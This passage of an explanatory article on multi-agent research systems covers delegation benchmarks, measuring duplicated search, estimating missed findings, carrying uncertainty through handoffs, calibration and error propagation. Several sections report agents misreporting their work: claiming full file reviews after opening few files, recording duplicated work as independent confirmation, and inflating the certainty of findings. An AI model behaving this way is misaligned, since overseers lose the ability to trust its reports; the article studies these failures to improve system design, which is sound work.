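| Eight search agents, answers combined by a language model | 56.5% |
| One search agent, then searches aimed at gaps | 62.2% |
| Eight search agents, then searches aimed at gaps | 74.5% |

Seven extra agents working on the whole question added barely a point. With two other search models, the vote among eight agents did worse than a single agent. The comparison favors Argus somewhat, because follow-up searches use extra tokens and Zhang, Su and colleagues trained the Navigator for this job. Even so, one agent with directed follow-ups beat eight without them. With 64 initial search agents, Argus reached 86.2%, but the searches used 25.6 million tokens per question, compared with 0.4 million for one agent. Each additional round also adds a wait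 for the slowest search.

For most research questions, the best combination is probably separate briefs in the first round and a smaller second round to fill the gaps. A shared list is more useful in runs that last for hours, where no lead agent can foresee all the work.

### How well current models delegate

Ding and colleagues measured delegation directly in MS-Eval, published in October 2026. They wrote an ideal plan for each of 166 office tasks, such as surveying the literature on a topic and preparing a presentation. The plans used subagents for 89 tasks and only the main agent for the other 77. Eight models then decided for themselves when and how to delegate. The table includes five of them.

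| Model | Delegated when the plan did not | Failed to delegate when the plan did | Share of planned subtasks covered | Share of delegated subtasks that were in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 66.7% | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 56.9% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 31.7% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 25.2% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 10.5% | 29.4% |

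The last two columns correspond loosely to gaps and wasted work. GPT-5.6 Sol covered the most planned subtasks, but over two thirds of what it delegated was not in the plan. The last column understates duplication because Ding and colleagues counted subagents that researched the same subtask at the same time as one, so two subagents running identical searches would not lower the score.

How closely a model followed the plan also did not reliably predict its success. Kimi K3 followed it less closely than most models, yet it was the only one that beat a single agent on success rate, speed and cost. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and each task cost $0.40 less. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer tasks with subagents available and cost $4.20 more per task. Some of the tasks thought to need delegation may not have needed it.

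Ding and colleagues also gave the ideal plans to one of the smaller models, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then delegated almost exactly as planned and solved about as many tasks as a single agent. On solved tasks, its scores imply about 13% fewer steps on the critical path, at roughly three times the cost.

In comparisons of individual runs, the version with subagents available did better in 625 cases, but in 305 of those the main agent had done all the work itself. Nearly half of the apparent benefits of delegation therefore came from runs with no delegation.

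### Measuring duplication

Since a score like MS-Eval's can hide repeated work, it is worth measuring duplication separately, using the trace. A simple rate for any number of subagents is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\bigcup_i S_i\right|}{\sum_i |S_i|}$$

where $S_i$ can be the queries subagent $i$ ran, the pages it opened or the findings it reported. If three subagents open 20 pages each and the team has opened 45 different pages in total, $D$ is 25%. The three versions of the measure can give quite different results.

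Queries are the easiest to collect. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared each query with the agent's previous one using the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two queries share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. It counted a score of 0.85 or more as a repeat. Agents that repeated queries more tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.83), but the study had only six agents, and only one repeated queries often.

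The same calculation works for queries from two subagents, but it only catches near-identical wording. "Semiconductor shortage 2025 supply chain" and "chip shortage current supply chains" are practically the same search, yet they share only two of eight distinct words, for a score of 0.25. "TSMC quarterly revenue by chip type 2021" and the same query for 2025 score 0.75, although they are for different figures.

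Comparing pages reveals overlap better than comparing queries, because two differently worded queries often lead to the same page. Argus merges findings from the same web address so that one page cannot count twice as support for a claim. This does not catch a press release that ten news sites have copied, so recording the original source also helps.

Findings matter most and are also the hardest to compare. It is easier to compare whole reports with the kind of similarity score used in the multilingual study, but a high score may not mean that the reports share ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that in 79% of cases, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that such a threshold means little without a baseline, since answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary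 and may score high even when their ideas differ. The multilingual study's human answers supply one baseline, but the 2026 paper proposes a stricter one, the typical similarity of answers that share a prompt but express different ideas.

This objection is serious for research reports, because one that finds chip supply secure and another that finds it fragile will use most of the same words. It is safer to break each report into claims, match those that state the same thing, and count how many claims each subagent made that no other did. A subagent with no unique claims either duplicated other subagents' work or confirmed it, and its sources usually show which.

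### Repeating work on purpose

Some repetition is worthwhile. *W&D* (2026), a study of agents that run several searches at once, includes a question about the share of parliamentary seats held by women in Northern Africa in 2021, according to United Nations data. An agent searching in parallel found several sources and chose an official UN report, which gave the right answer, while an agent searching one query at a time relied on an unofficial database and got it wrong. This is a single example that the researchers picked from the traces, but it shows that a second search can add a different source and a reason to prefer one over the other.

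Accidental duplication rarely adds either, and agents can mistake it for confirmation. After the two CORAL agents built the same feature, one recorded its version as independent confirmation, although both had started from the same code and made nearly the same changes.

To get real confirmation, a lead agent should choose the claim to check in advance, usually one the conclusion depends on. The second subagent's brief should leave out the first answer, so that the subagent can't simply agree with it, and should require a different original source. Running the second subagent on a different model may also help. This doubles the work for one claim instead of the whole question.

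### Estimating what every agent missed

Repeated searches can also be used to estimate how much remains unfound. Anthropic's August 2026 post provides the numbers for an example. Its researchers gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, the researchers also ran independent agents, each assigned its own section of code.

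The coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets, so the coordinating agents missed nine that the independent agents found. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents therefore gained a lot from being free to search elsewhere, and the experiment can't show how much the forum itself contributed.

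Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. If two searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ items with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The following calculation is the author's own, not Anthropic's. Half of 266 is 133, so the estimate for the shared area is 21 × 133 / 12, or about 233 flaws. The two groups together found 133 + 21 − 12 = 142 of them, so both missed about 91. Because the groups found only 12 flaws in common, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 170 to 390.

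The formula assumes that finding an item in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Agents that search in similar ways break this assumption, because the same items are easy for all of them. Suppose there are 300 flaws, 100 easy and 200 hard. One group finds 80 easy and 20 hard ones, and another finds 50 easy and 10 hard ones. On average they will share about 41, nearly all of them easy, and the estimate will be 100 × 60 / 41, or about 146, which is less than half the true number.

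A shared search tool makes this worse. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested how well agents find the papers that inspired a piece of research. The search tool's top 100 results contained 70% of the correct papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest. Two agents using that tool could return identical lists, and the formula would then estimate that no papers were missing.

The estimate can also be too high if two groups search different places, because they will then share few finds even when each search is thorough. This may have happened in Anthropic's experiment if the coordinating agents covered parts of the core directories that no independent agent had been assigned.

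For a research question, the method requires two subagents with the same brief, ideally running on different models and using different search tools. If one finds 40 AI companies and the other finds 30, with 24 in common, the merged list has 46 companies and the estimated total is 50. The lead agent should treat four as the minimum number of missing companies and start another search.

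## Reporting findings without losing the uncertainty

Even a thorough search can mislead the lead agent if the subagents don't report how sure they are of their findings. Suppose a subagent is asked how many vehicles carmakers could not build in 2021, and it finds three published estimates based on different counting methods.

1. The subagent compares the sources and leans slightly toward the first. If it put probabilities on the three, they would be 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.
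2. The brief asks for one estimate, so the subagent picks the first.
3. Its report gives that estimate in a plain sentence with a citation.
4. The lead agent uses the estimate to calculate the carmakers' lost revenue.

A subagent that had put 0.95 on the first estimate would have sent exactly the same sentence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, write this as

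$$\pi_1 \neq \pi_2, \qquad \Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) = y^*$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two subagents' probabilities, $\Phi$ is the step that picks the top candidate, and $y^*$ is the answer passed on. Any reliability score that the lead agent works out from $y^*$ alone has to be the same in both cases. The lead agent can still check the estimate, but it has no reason to check this one before any other.

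They use the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when a doubtful finding is passed on without any sign of its uncertainty and later agents trust it too much. In one of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but an agent might report only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A checking agent could find sources for both statements and still not notice that the question has two possible answers.

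### How much doubt a second agent can recover

Shi and colleagues tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a very small language model, on 600 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. The model searched the web and answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and measured how widely they spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

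Here $p_i$ is the share of the 20 answers in group $i$. $H$ is zero if all the answers agree and grows as they spread across more groups. Questions with a high $H$ counted as uncertain. A second component then had to identify the uncertain questions from what the first agent passed on.

| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
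| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen uncertain question gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores based on a written description separated uncertain questions from stable ones fairly well, and scores based on the internal state did better.

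The accuracy column is harder to interpret because Qwen-1.5B was unsure about most questions. It gave about eight different answers per question, and 79% of the questions met a strict definition of high uncertainty. If the test questions had the same mix, labeling them all uncertain would have matched the accuracy of the written description.

The test also covered only part of what good research requires. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. The second component sorted questions but did not use the result to improve answers. Shi and colleagues also plot lower overconfidence in several models that received an uncertainty signal, but they don't report the numbers or the design of that comparison.

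Their proposal goes beyond this evidence. They want agents to attach part of their internal state to each handoff, as a risk score derived from it, as a few extra input vectors, or as the activations themselves. This requires compatible models and access to their internals, which most commercial interfaces do not provide. People also can't read such a signal. For most research systems, the practical choice is what to write in the handoff text.

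### How rewriting strengthens claims

A lead agent can remove a subagent's clearly stated doubt when it rewrites the finding. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by having five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human view better than a typical human annotator's did, although the annotators agreed with each other only weakly.

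When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When they rewrote findings as news, the figure reached 75.3%. Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. For example, a radiologist said that lung disease might explain a feature of a scan, and one model rewrote this to say that it did.

In the test closest to a subagent's report, Belem and colleagues had models summarize 500 academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims they kept, and they raised it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers validated their sentence-level measure against human judgments but have not done so for the document-level measure used here.

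Further handoffs can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, though, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Larger models only sometimes did better. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

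Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty also helped, but changes were still common. They fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With these instructions, the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. A lead agent can avoid much of this risk by copying important sentences instead of paraphrasing them.

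Some hedges are easier to lose than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries dropped conversational expressions of doubt and added a smaller number of formal ones.

Research agents can also overstate findings when they combine sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from AI-written research reports, gathered the relevant evidence from the underlying documents, and scored how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. Across seven systems and four datasets, the agents consistently made stronger claims than the evidence supported, and they tended to turn conflicting sources into a single confident account.

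Agents also overstate how much work they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a collection of files, and those that opened under 10% of the files were about as likely to report a full review as those that opened almost all of them. Agents that falsely reported a full review were 1.8 times as likely to miss a planted defect as agents that opened every file. Requiring the use of subagents improved coverage and reduced false reports overall, but agents still claimed a full review in 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

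A report can mislead even when all its numbers are right. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro that compared two programs for detecting objects in images. They scored 0.0152 and 0.1495 on a measure where a usable detector scores well above 0.5. The agent's headline reported a 9.8-fold improvement. The ratio is correct, but neither detector works, which a reader would have seen at once from the two scores.

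### Three findings and one conclusion

Small doubts matter more when a conclusion depends on several findings. Suppose the lead agent wants to conclude that a new factory owned by Halvek, an invented chipmaker, will shorten carmakers' waiting times in 2025. It needs three findings to be true:

- The factory opened on schedule (confidence 0.9).
- It makes the kind of chip that carmakers lack (0.7).
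- Carmakers have reserved most of its output (0.6).

If a conclusion depends on three independent findings with a 90%, 70% and 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 38%. But if the reports state the findings without their uncertainty, the lead agent will probably treat the conclusion as settled.

The findings may not be independent. In general, the lead agent should multiply conditional probabilities:

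$$P(A,B,C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A,B)$$

Without information about how the findings are related, the probability that all three are correct can be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60. It is lowest if no two of them can fail together, so that their failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 0.8. It is highest if the first two can fail only when the third also fails.

For two findings, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact relationship:

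$$P(B,C) = p_B\,p_C + \rho\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)\,p_C(1-p_C)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is positive if the two findings tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the second and third findings come from the same press release and have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both are true then rises from 0.42 to 0.53. If the first finding is independent of them, the chance that all three are true is 0.48.

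Errors in the stated confidences can have the opposite effect. If each of the three figures is ten percentage points too high, correcting them lowers the product, assuming independence, from 0.38 to 0.24. Lin and colleagues observed both effects in real agent runs. On short chains of questions, overconfidence dominated, and multiplying the stated confidences overestimated reliability. On long tasks in a simulated household, the dependence between steps also had a substantial effect.

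The lead agent also has to determine whether the conclusion depends on all three findings. If any one of them would be enough, the probability that the conclusion is supported would be 0.988 if the findings were independent, and at least 0.9 under any form of dependence.

### Ways to carry doubt forward

| Form | What the lead agent learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge ("probably") | That some doubt exists | Vague, and easily lost in rewriting |
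| Numerical confidence | Which findings are weakest, and roughly how they combine | Often too high, and gives no reason for the doubt |
| Rejected alternatives | Whether the choice was close, and what else could be true | Leaves out anything the subagent never considered |
| Quoted passage with its provenance | What the source claims and how firmly | Gives no indication of contrary evidence elsewhere |
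| Internal model state | Doubt that the subagent did not put into words | Unreadable to people, and needs access to the model |

Hedging words are a weak signal of a model's certainty even before anyone rewrites them. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models hedge often but that their hedging does not reliably track how certain they are.

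A quoted passage is less likely to lose its uncertainty because it keeps the source's own hedges. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a research agent should link each important claim to the specific evidence for it, in a way that keeps contradictions visible. A record of the agent's searches is not enough because it does not show how a page bears on the claim.

It is usually best to report a confidence number together with the reason for it, because a confidence of 0.6 could come from several problems that need different responses. If two sources disagree, the lead agent needs to compare them. If evidence is missing, it needs to search again, and if the brief was unclear, it needs to correct the brief.

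### How far to trust a stated confidence

An agent is calibrated if its findings turn out to be true as often as its stated confidence implies. About 90% of the findings it reports at 0.9 should be true. A common measure of the gap is expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

The calculation sorts $N$ findings into groups by stated confidence. For each group $b$, $n_b$ is the number of findings, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that were right and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average stated confidence. Suppose someone has checked 50 findings that a subagent reported at 0.9, of which 35 were right, and 50 that it reported at 0.6, of which 30 were right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.1. The lead agent should treat this subagent's 0.9 as roughly 0.7, although with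 only 50 findings that estimate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

Calibration alone does not make confidence scores useful. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help the lead agent decide which findings to check.

Without special training, agents' confidence is often much too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found the same problem in a newer model, GPT-5.1, whose confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks tested, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. In the runs that Lin and colleagues analyzed, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict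 success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

An apparently good result can be misleading. Matsnev scored each run by the geometric mean of the confidences from its steps, and this score predicted failure well in a simulated household. But random numbers in place of the confidences predicted failure about as well. Failed runs were longer, and the geometric mean tends to fall as more numbers go into it.

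### The cost of asking for uncertainty

Matsnev also found signs that asking an agent about uncertainty can distract it from its task. The study compared three prompts across five models and five benchmarks, which covered shopping, household and website tasks. All the agents worked alone.

| What the prompt asked for | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Confidence in each action, with an explanation | 28.6% |
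| The same, with past answers kept in the agent's history | 27.8% |
| The same, and an assessment of whether the request was clear | 27.0% |

All three prompts included a request for confidence, so the study cannot measure how much the request itself lowers scores. The 1.6-point drop is also small enough that it could be chance, since each average covers at most 2,500 runs, which gives the difference a standard error of about one point.

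Results varied more between tasks than the averages show. Between the first and last prompts, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on the website tasks and from 31.9% to 26.1% on shopping, but rose slightly in the simulated household. Matsnev read runs that failed only with the longest prompt and found that the agents had often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do next.

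The extra question did help agents recognize unclear requests. In versions of the benchmarks where half the requests left out important details, agents with the longest prompt had an F1 score about 0.28 higher than agents with the shortest prompt. F1 combines the share of unclear requests that agents flagged with the share of their flags that were right.

For research, a sensible compromise is to ask the subagent to report its uncertainty once, after it has finished searching, so that it can focus on the search until then. Matsnev did not test this arrangement.

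### Training agents to report and use confidence

Training can make agents' confidence scores much more useful. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents based on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to send a confidence score with each answer and to act on it.

After answering, the first agent writes a short assessment of how reliable its answer is. The software does not ask it to write down a number. Instead, it compares the model's raw scores for two possible next tokens, one meaning high confidence and the other low:

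$$c = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. During training, the agent earns a reward for a correct answer and a separate reward of $1 - (Y-c)^2$ for its confidence $c$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns a confidence reward of 0.19, while one given with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.91. Another training signal adjusts $c$ directly toward the correct value.

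The researchers then stop training the first agent and train the second on the first agent's real reports, including the wrong ones. They give extra weight to the points where the confidence figure changed what the second agent was likely to write.

They tested three arrangements. In a sequential handoff, the second agent continues the search from the first agent's answer. In report fusion, the second agent combines two reports on the same subquestion. In answer review, it checks and may revise a complete answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The single agent and the team without confidence had also been trained on the task.

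| Arrangement | Single agent | Team without confidence | Team with trained confidence | Same team, confidence hidden | Same team, random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential handoff | 50.5 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Report fusion | 50.5 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Answer review, logic | 71.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| Answer review, mathematics | 72.8 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

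In the sequential handoff, the team without confidence scores did worse than a single agent, and the team with trained confidence scores did 8.5 points better. The second agent ran more searches when the first agent's confidence was low. Hiding the scores removed most of the gain, though this test may exaggerate their value because the team had learned to rely on them. Hiding them made little difference in answer review, where the second agent could judge the solution itself, but random scores misled it.

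Passing a badly trained confidence score between agents can be worse than passing none. When Fan and colleagues left out the direct training signal for confidence, accuracy in report fusion fell to 51.8%, three points below the team that passed no confidence. When the agents wrote their confidence as text instead, accuracy in the sequential handoff fell from 59.0% to 50.0%.

The second agent also gives a confidence for the final answer. When the system answered only the 20% of questions with the highest confidence, it got 86% to 97% of them right, depending on the task. Rechecking helped less. In the sequential handoff, another round of search for the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence raised overall accuracy by 0.74 points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17.

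All these questions had known answers, which the training requires to determine whether a response is correct. Many research conclusions have no known answer to check against. The results strongly support passing on well-calibrated confidence, but they do not justify trusting a confidence score that an ordinary subagent writes because its brief asks for one.

### A report format

The following report covers the third Halvek finding. The company, sources and quotations are all invented.

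| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as understood | Have carmakers reserved more than half of the new factory's output for 2025? |
| Finding | Probably yes, about two thirds |
| Confidence | 0.6, the subagent's own estimate, not yet calibrated |
| Alternatives | Firm orders cover less than half, and the rest are options that carmakers can drop (0.25); the figure covers all Halvek factories, so the share here is unknown (0.15) |
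| Supporting passage | "Automotive customers have committed to approximately two-thirds of planned 2025 output." |
| Provenance | Halvek press release, February 12, 2025, fourth paragraph; found by subagent 2 |
| Evidence against | Trade magazine, April 3, 2025: one carmaker calls its order "an option" |
| Reason for doubt | Unclear whether "committed" means a binding contract |
| Shared sources | The finding about the kind of chip relies on the same press release |
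| Work done | 11 searches, 6 pages opened (from the trace) |
| Looked for, not found | Contracts; any mention of Halvek in carmakers' own filings |
| What would settle it | The note on customer commitments in Halvek's half-year accounts |

Software should fill in the description of the work done directly from the trace, since agents often exaggerate what they did. It should also check that the quoted passage appears on the page. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent can save a guess in memory and later present it as a fact, so if the system stores the finding, it should store the confidence and the reason for doubt with it.

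A complete entry is worth the tokens only for findings the conclusion depends on. For minor facts, the claim, the quoted passage and the source are enough.

The lead agent can identify that two of the three findings in the Halvek report rely on one press release. If those two tend to be right or wrong together and the first is independent of them, the chance that all three are true is between 0.38 and 0.54. The lead agent should therefore write that the factory may shorten waiting times, and explain that this depends on orders that may not be binding. It can then look for the half-year accounts. If they raise the probability of the third finding to 0.95, the chance that all three are true, assuming independence, rises from 0.38 to 0.60, and the finding about the kind of chip becomes the least certain.

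## How one agent's mistake reaches the conclusion

The subagent in the Halvek example said that its finding was uncertain. Subagents also report false findings, and a false claim can support sentences that never mention it. Suppose the subagent checking whether the factory opened on schedule finds a news item about an opening ceremony in March 2025. It concludes that the factory is making chips, although production will not start until 2026.

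1. The subagent reports that the factory opened in March 2025 and links to the news item.
2. The lead agent removes the question of when production starts from its plan. It adds a new one, how much the factory has shortened waiting times.
3. In the next brief, the lead agent tells another subagent that the factory has been making chips since March, and asks for waiting times before and after.
4. That subagent finds correct figures, 30 weeks in February and 24 in June. Because of the brief, it credits the factory with the improvement.
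5. The lead agent writes that new supply has cut waiting times by six weeks, and cites the page with the figures.

A checking agent that compares the two numbers with the cited page will find nothing wrong. The lead agent also has two reports that seem to agree about the factory, but the second subagent got the claim from the lead agent's own brief.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. The second case is harder to detect. In this example, the final answer doesn't include the factory's opening date, so searching for "March 2025" won't find the error. Someone has to work out which sentences depend on the factory being in operation.

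### Errors carried through real runs

The clearest records of errors carrying forward come from single agents that built on their own earlier steps. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a test of how well agents use scientific software, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to reconstruct the structure of archangiumide, a large ring-shaped molecule. The agent spent most of its 68 steps enlarging the image and mapping atoms and bonds by hand. It inverted one stereocenter, giving that atom's neighbors the mirror image of their true arrangement, and every later conversion to another format reproduced the mistake.

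Those conversions all worked as intended, but that was no evidence that the molecule was right. In a chemistry task of nearly the same length, on variants of the HIV drug lenacapavir, the same model succeeded. *OSWorld-Science* attributes the difference to checking against the source rather than against the agent's own reconstruction, and found that the number of checks mattered less. *SciWorkBench* (2026), another benchmark of scientific work, found that agents often treat code that runs or a file that appears as enough evidence of progress and don't go back to earlier steps.

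*TxBench-PP* (2026) examines 1,834 failed runs on preclinical pharmacology tasks. In one task, an agent had data from an experiment that disables genes one at a time, using molecular "guides" to direct the cut. Some guides match several places in the genome, and the agent should have removed them before combining the rest into a score for each gene. It left them in, which filled its list of essential genes with false entries from families of similar genes, an error that correct calculations in later steps would not fix.

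A wrong input does not always change an agent's decision. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol received predictions of how likely each of 2,009 compounds was to block hERG, a channel in heart cells that drugs should not block. The agent chose 402 compounds to measure, and separately decided which compounds to test and which to advance without testing. It then received altered predictions. With one type of alteration, the list of 402 stayed the same, and the testing decisions changed for one of eight sets of predictions. With the other type, the list and the testing decisions each changed for six of the eight sets.

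Every change to the list replaced one known blocker with another, so the list contained 351 known blockers both before and after the error. The usual measure of quality, which counts known blockers, would not have shown that the error had affected the decision.

### When every part has to be right

The damage an error does depends on how the conclusion uses each agent's work. In drug discovery, researchers choose a protein to target, find molecules that act on it, and then improve the best ones. *Mozi* (2026), which describes a drug-discovery system, points out that if an agent starts with a variant of the protein that plays no part in the disease, all the later computation is worthless. In a search for one obscure fact, by contrast, the other subagents can fail as long as one finds it. A list of companies is in between, since a wrong entry spoils only one line.

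For a conclusion that needs every part to be right, a simple model gives the chance of failure. Suppose there are $n$ necessary subtasks, each with a probability $p$ of a wrong result, and the lead agent catches and corrects each error with probability $d$. An error gets through from any one subtask with probability $p(1-d)$, so that subtask is sound with probability $1-p(1-d)$. If the subtasks are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is this number multiplied by itself $n$ times. The conclusion fails in all other cases:

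$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1 - \big(1 - p(1-d)\big)^n$$

With an error rate of 5% per subtask, the model gives these chances of failure:

| Necessary subtasks | No errors caught | 60% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| 8 | 34% | 15% | 4% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% | 10% |

Eight subagents that are each right 95% of the time therefore produce a wrong conclusion about a third of the time if nobody catches their mistakes. To reduce that error rate to 5%, the lead agent would have to catch 87% of the mistakes.

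The chance of failure, when small, is roughly $np(1-d)$, so halving the number of findings that a conclusion depends on helps about as much as catching half the errors, and it may be much easier. In the Halvek example, the lead agent could report the waiting times without explaining them, and its conclusion would no longer depend on the opening date.

The model also leaves out cases where the lead agent replaces a correct finding with a wrong one. If this happens at a rate $f$, the error rate per subtask becomes $p(1-d) + (1-p)f$. With eight subtasks, $d = 0.6$ and $f = 2\%$, the chance of failure rises from 15% to 27%. When $f$ is about 3.2%, the lead agent adds as many errors as it removes.

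In a search where one success is enough, the team fails to find the answer only if every subagent misses it. If each of eight independent subagents has a 50% chance of missing a fact, the chance that all eight miss it is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. But the lead agent still has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. If it does so 70% of the time, the team succeeds about 70% of the time, and adding more subagents will hardly help.

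### What breaks the independence assumption

Both calculations assume that errors in different subtasks are independent, which is often untrue if subagents share a source or run on the same model. The lead agent's checks may not be independent either, because it is unlikely to flag a false claim in a report if it put that claim in the brief.

As with the three Halvek findings, the result depends on whether errors tend to occur together. If eight subtasks are all necessary, each has a 5% error rate, and no errors are caught, the chance of failure is 5% when the errors always coincide and 40% when they never do. The formula gives 34%. In the search, shared errors instead make failure more likely, raising its chance from 0.4% to 50% if all eight subagents always miss the fact together.

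When each subtask builds on the one before, the formula can give the correct chance of failure but understate the damage. Suppose one wrong result makes every later result wrong. The chance that the last of eight results is wrong is still 34%, but the average number of wrong results per run rises from 0.4 to 1.6. The wrong results will also tend to agree because they share a premise.

The formula is too pessimistic if some subtasks don't matter. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined traces of research agents and found at least one error in most failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones. The agents searched often, with a relatively low error rate. The rate was much higher when they chose between candidates or wrote the final answer. Some less frequent mistakes, including skipping checks and sticking with an early candidate, were more strongly associated with failure.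 A lead agent with limited time should therefore probably spend more of it rechecking the evidence for its choice than rechecking every search.

### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues give two very different figures for how much a team amplifies errors. The first compares failed tasks:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

$P$ is the share of tasks solved, so a value of 1.2 for the first figure means that the team fails 20% more often than a single agent. The second figure, trace-level error amplification, is an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on an analysis of the tokens in the traces.

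| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column follows directly from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues themselves put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3.

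The single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures. The figure of 17.2 therefore cannot mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

Even as a measure of extra work, the trace-level factor is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Independent agents have a much higher factor than centralized teams, yet they took only 58% more turns than a single agent, compared with 285% more for centralized teams. Independent agents also had no coordination failures, because they did not coordinate. The researchers used a single constant factor for each arrangement across all six benchmarks. In their statistical model, the factor had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.658), and they concluded that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between arrangements.

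In the study's three arrangements where agents can check each other's work, factual error rates were on average 22.7% lower than a single agent's, and 31.4% lower on the finance questions, where the answers are numbers that agents can verify. Among independent agents, the rate was 4.6% higher. Centralized teams were especially good at keeping track of information from earlier steps, leaving out something they needed in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. Hybrid teams made more numerical errors than the baseline because rounding mistakes spread between agents.

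Fewer factual errors did not bring centralized teams a higher success rate, probably because messages used up part of their fixed budget.

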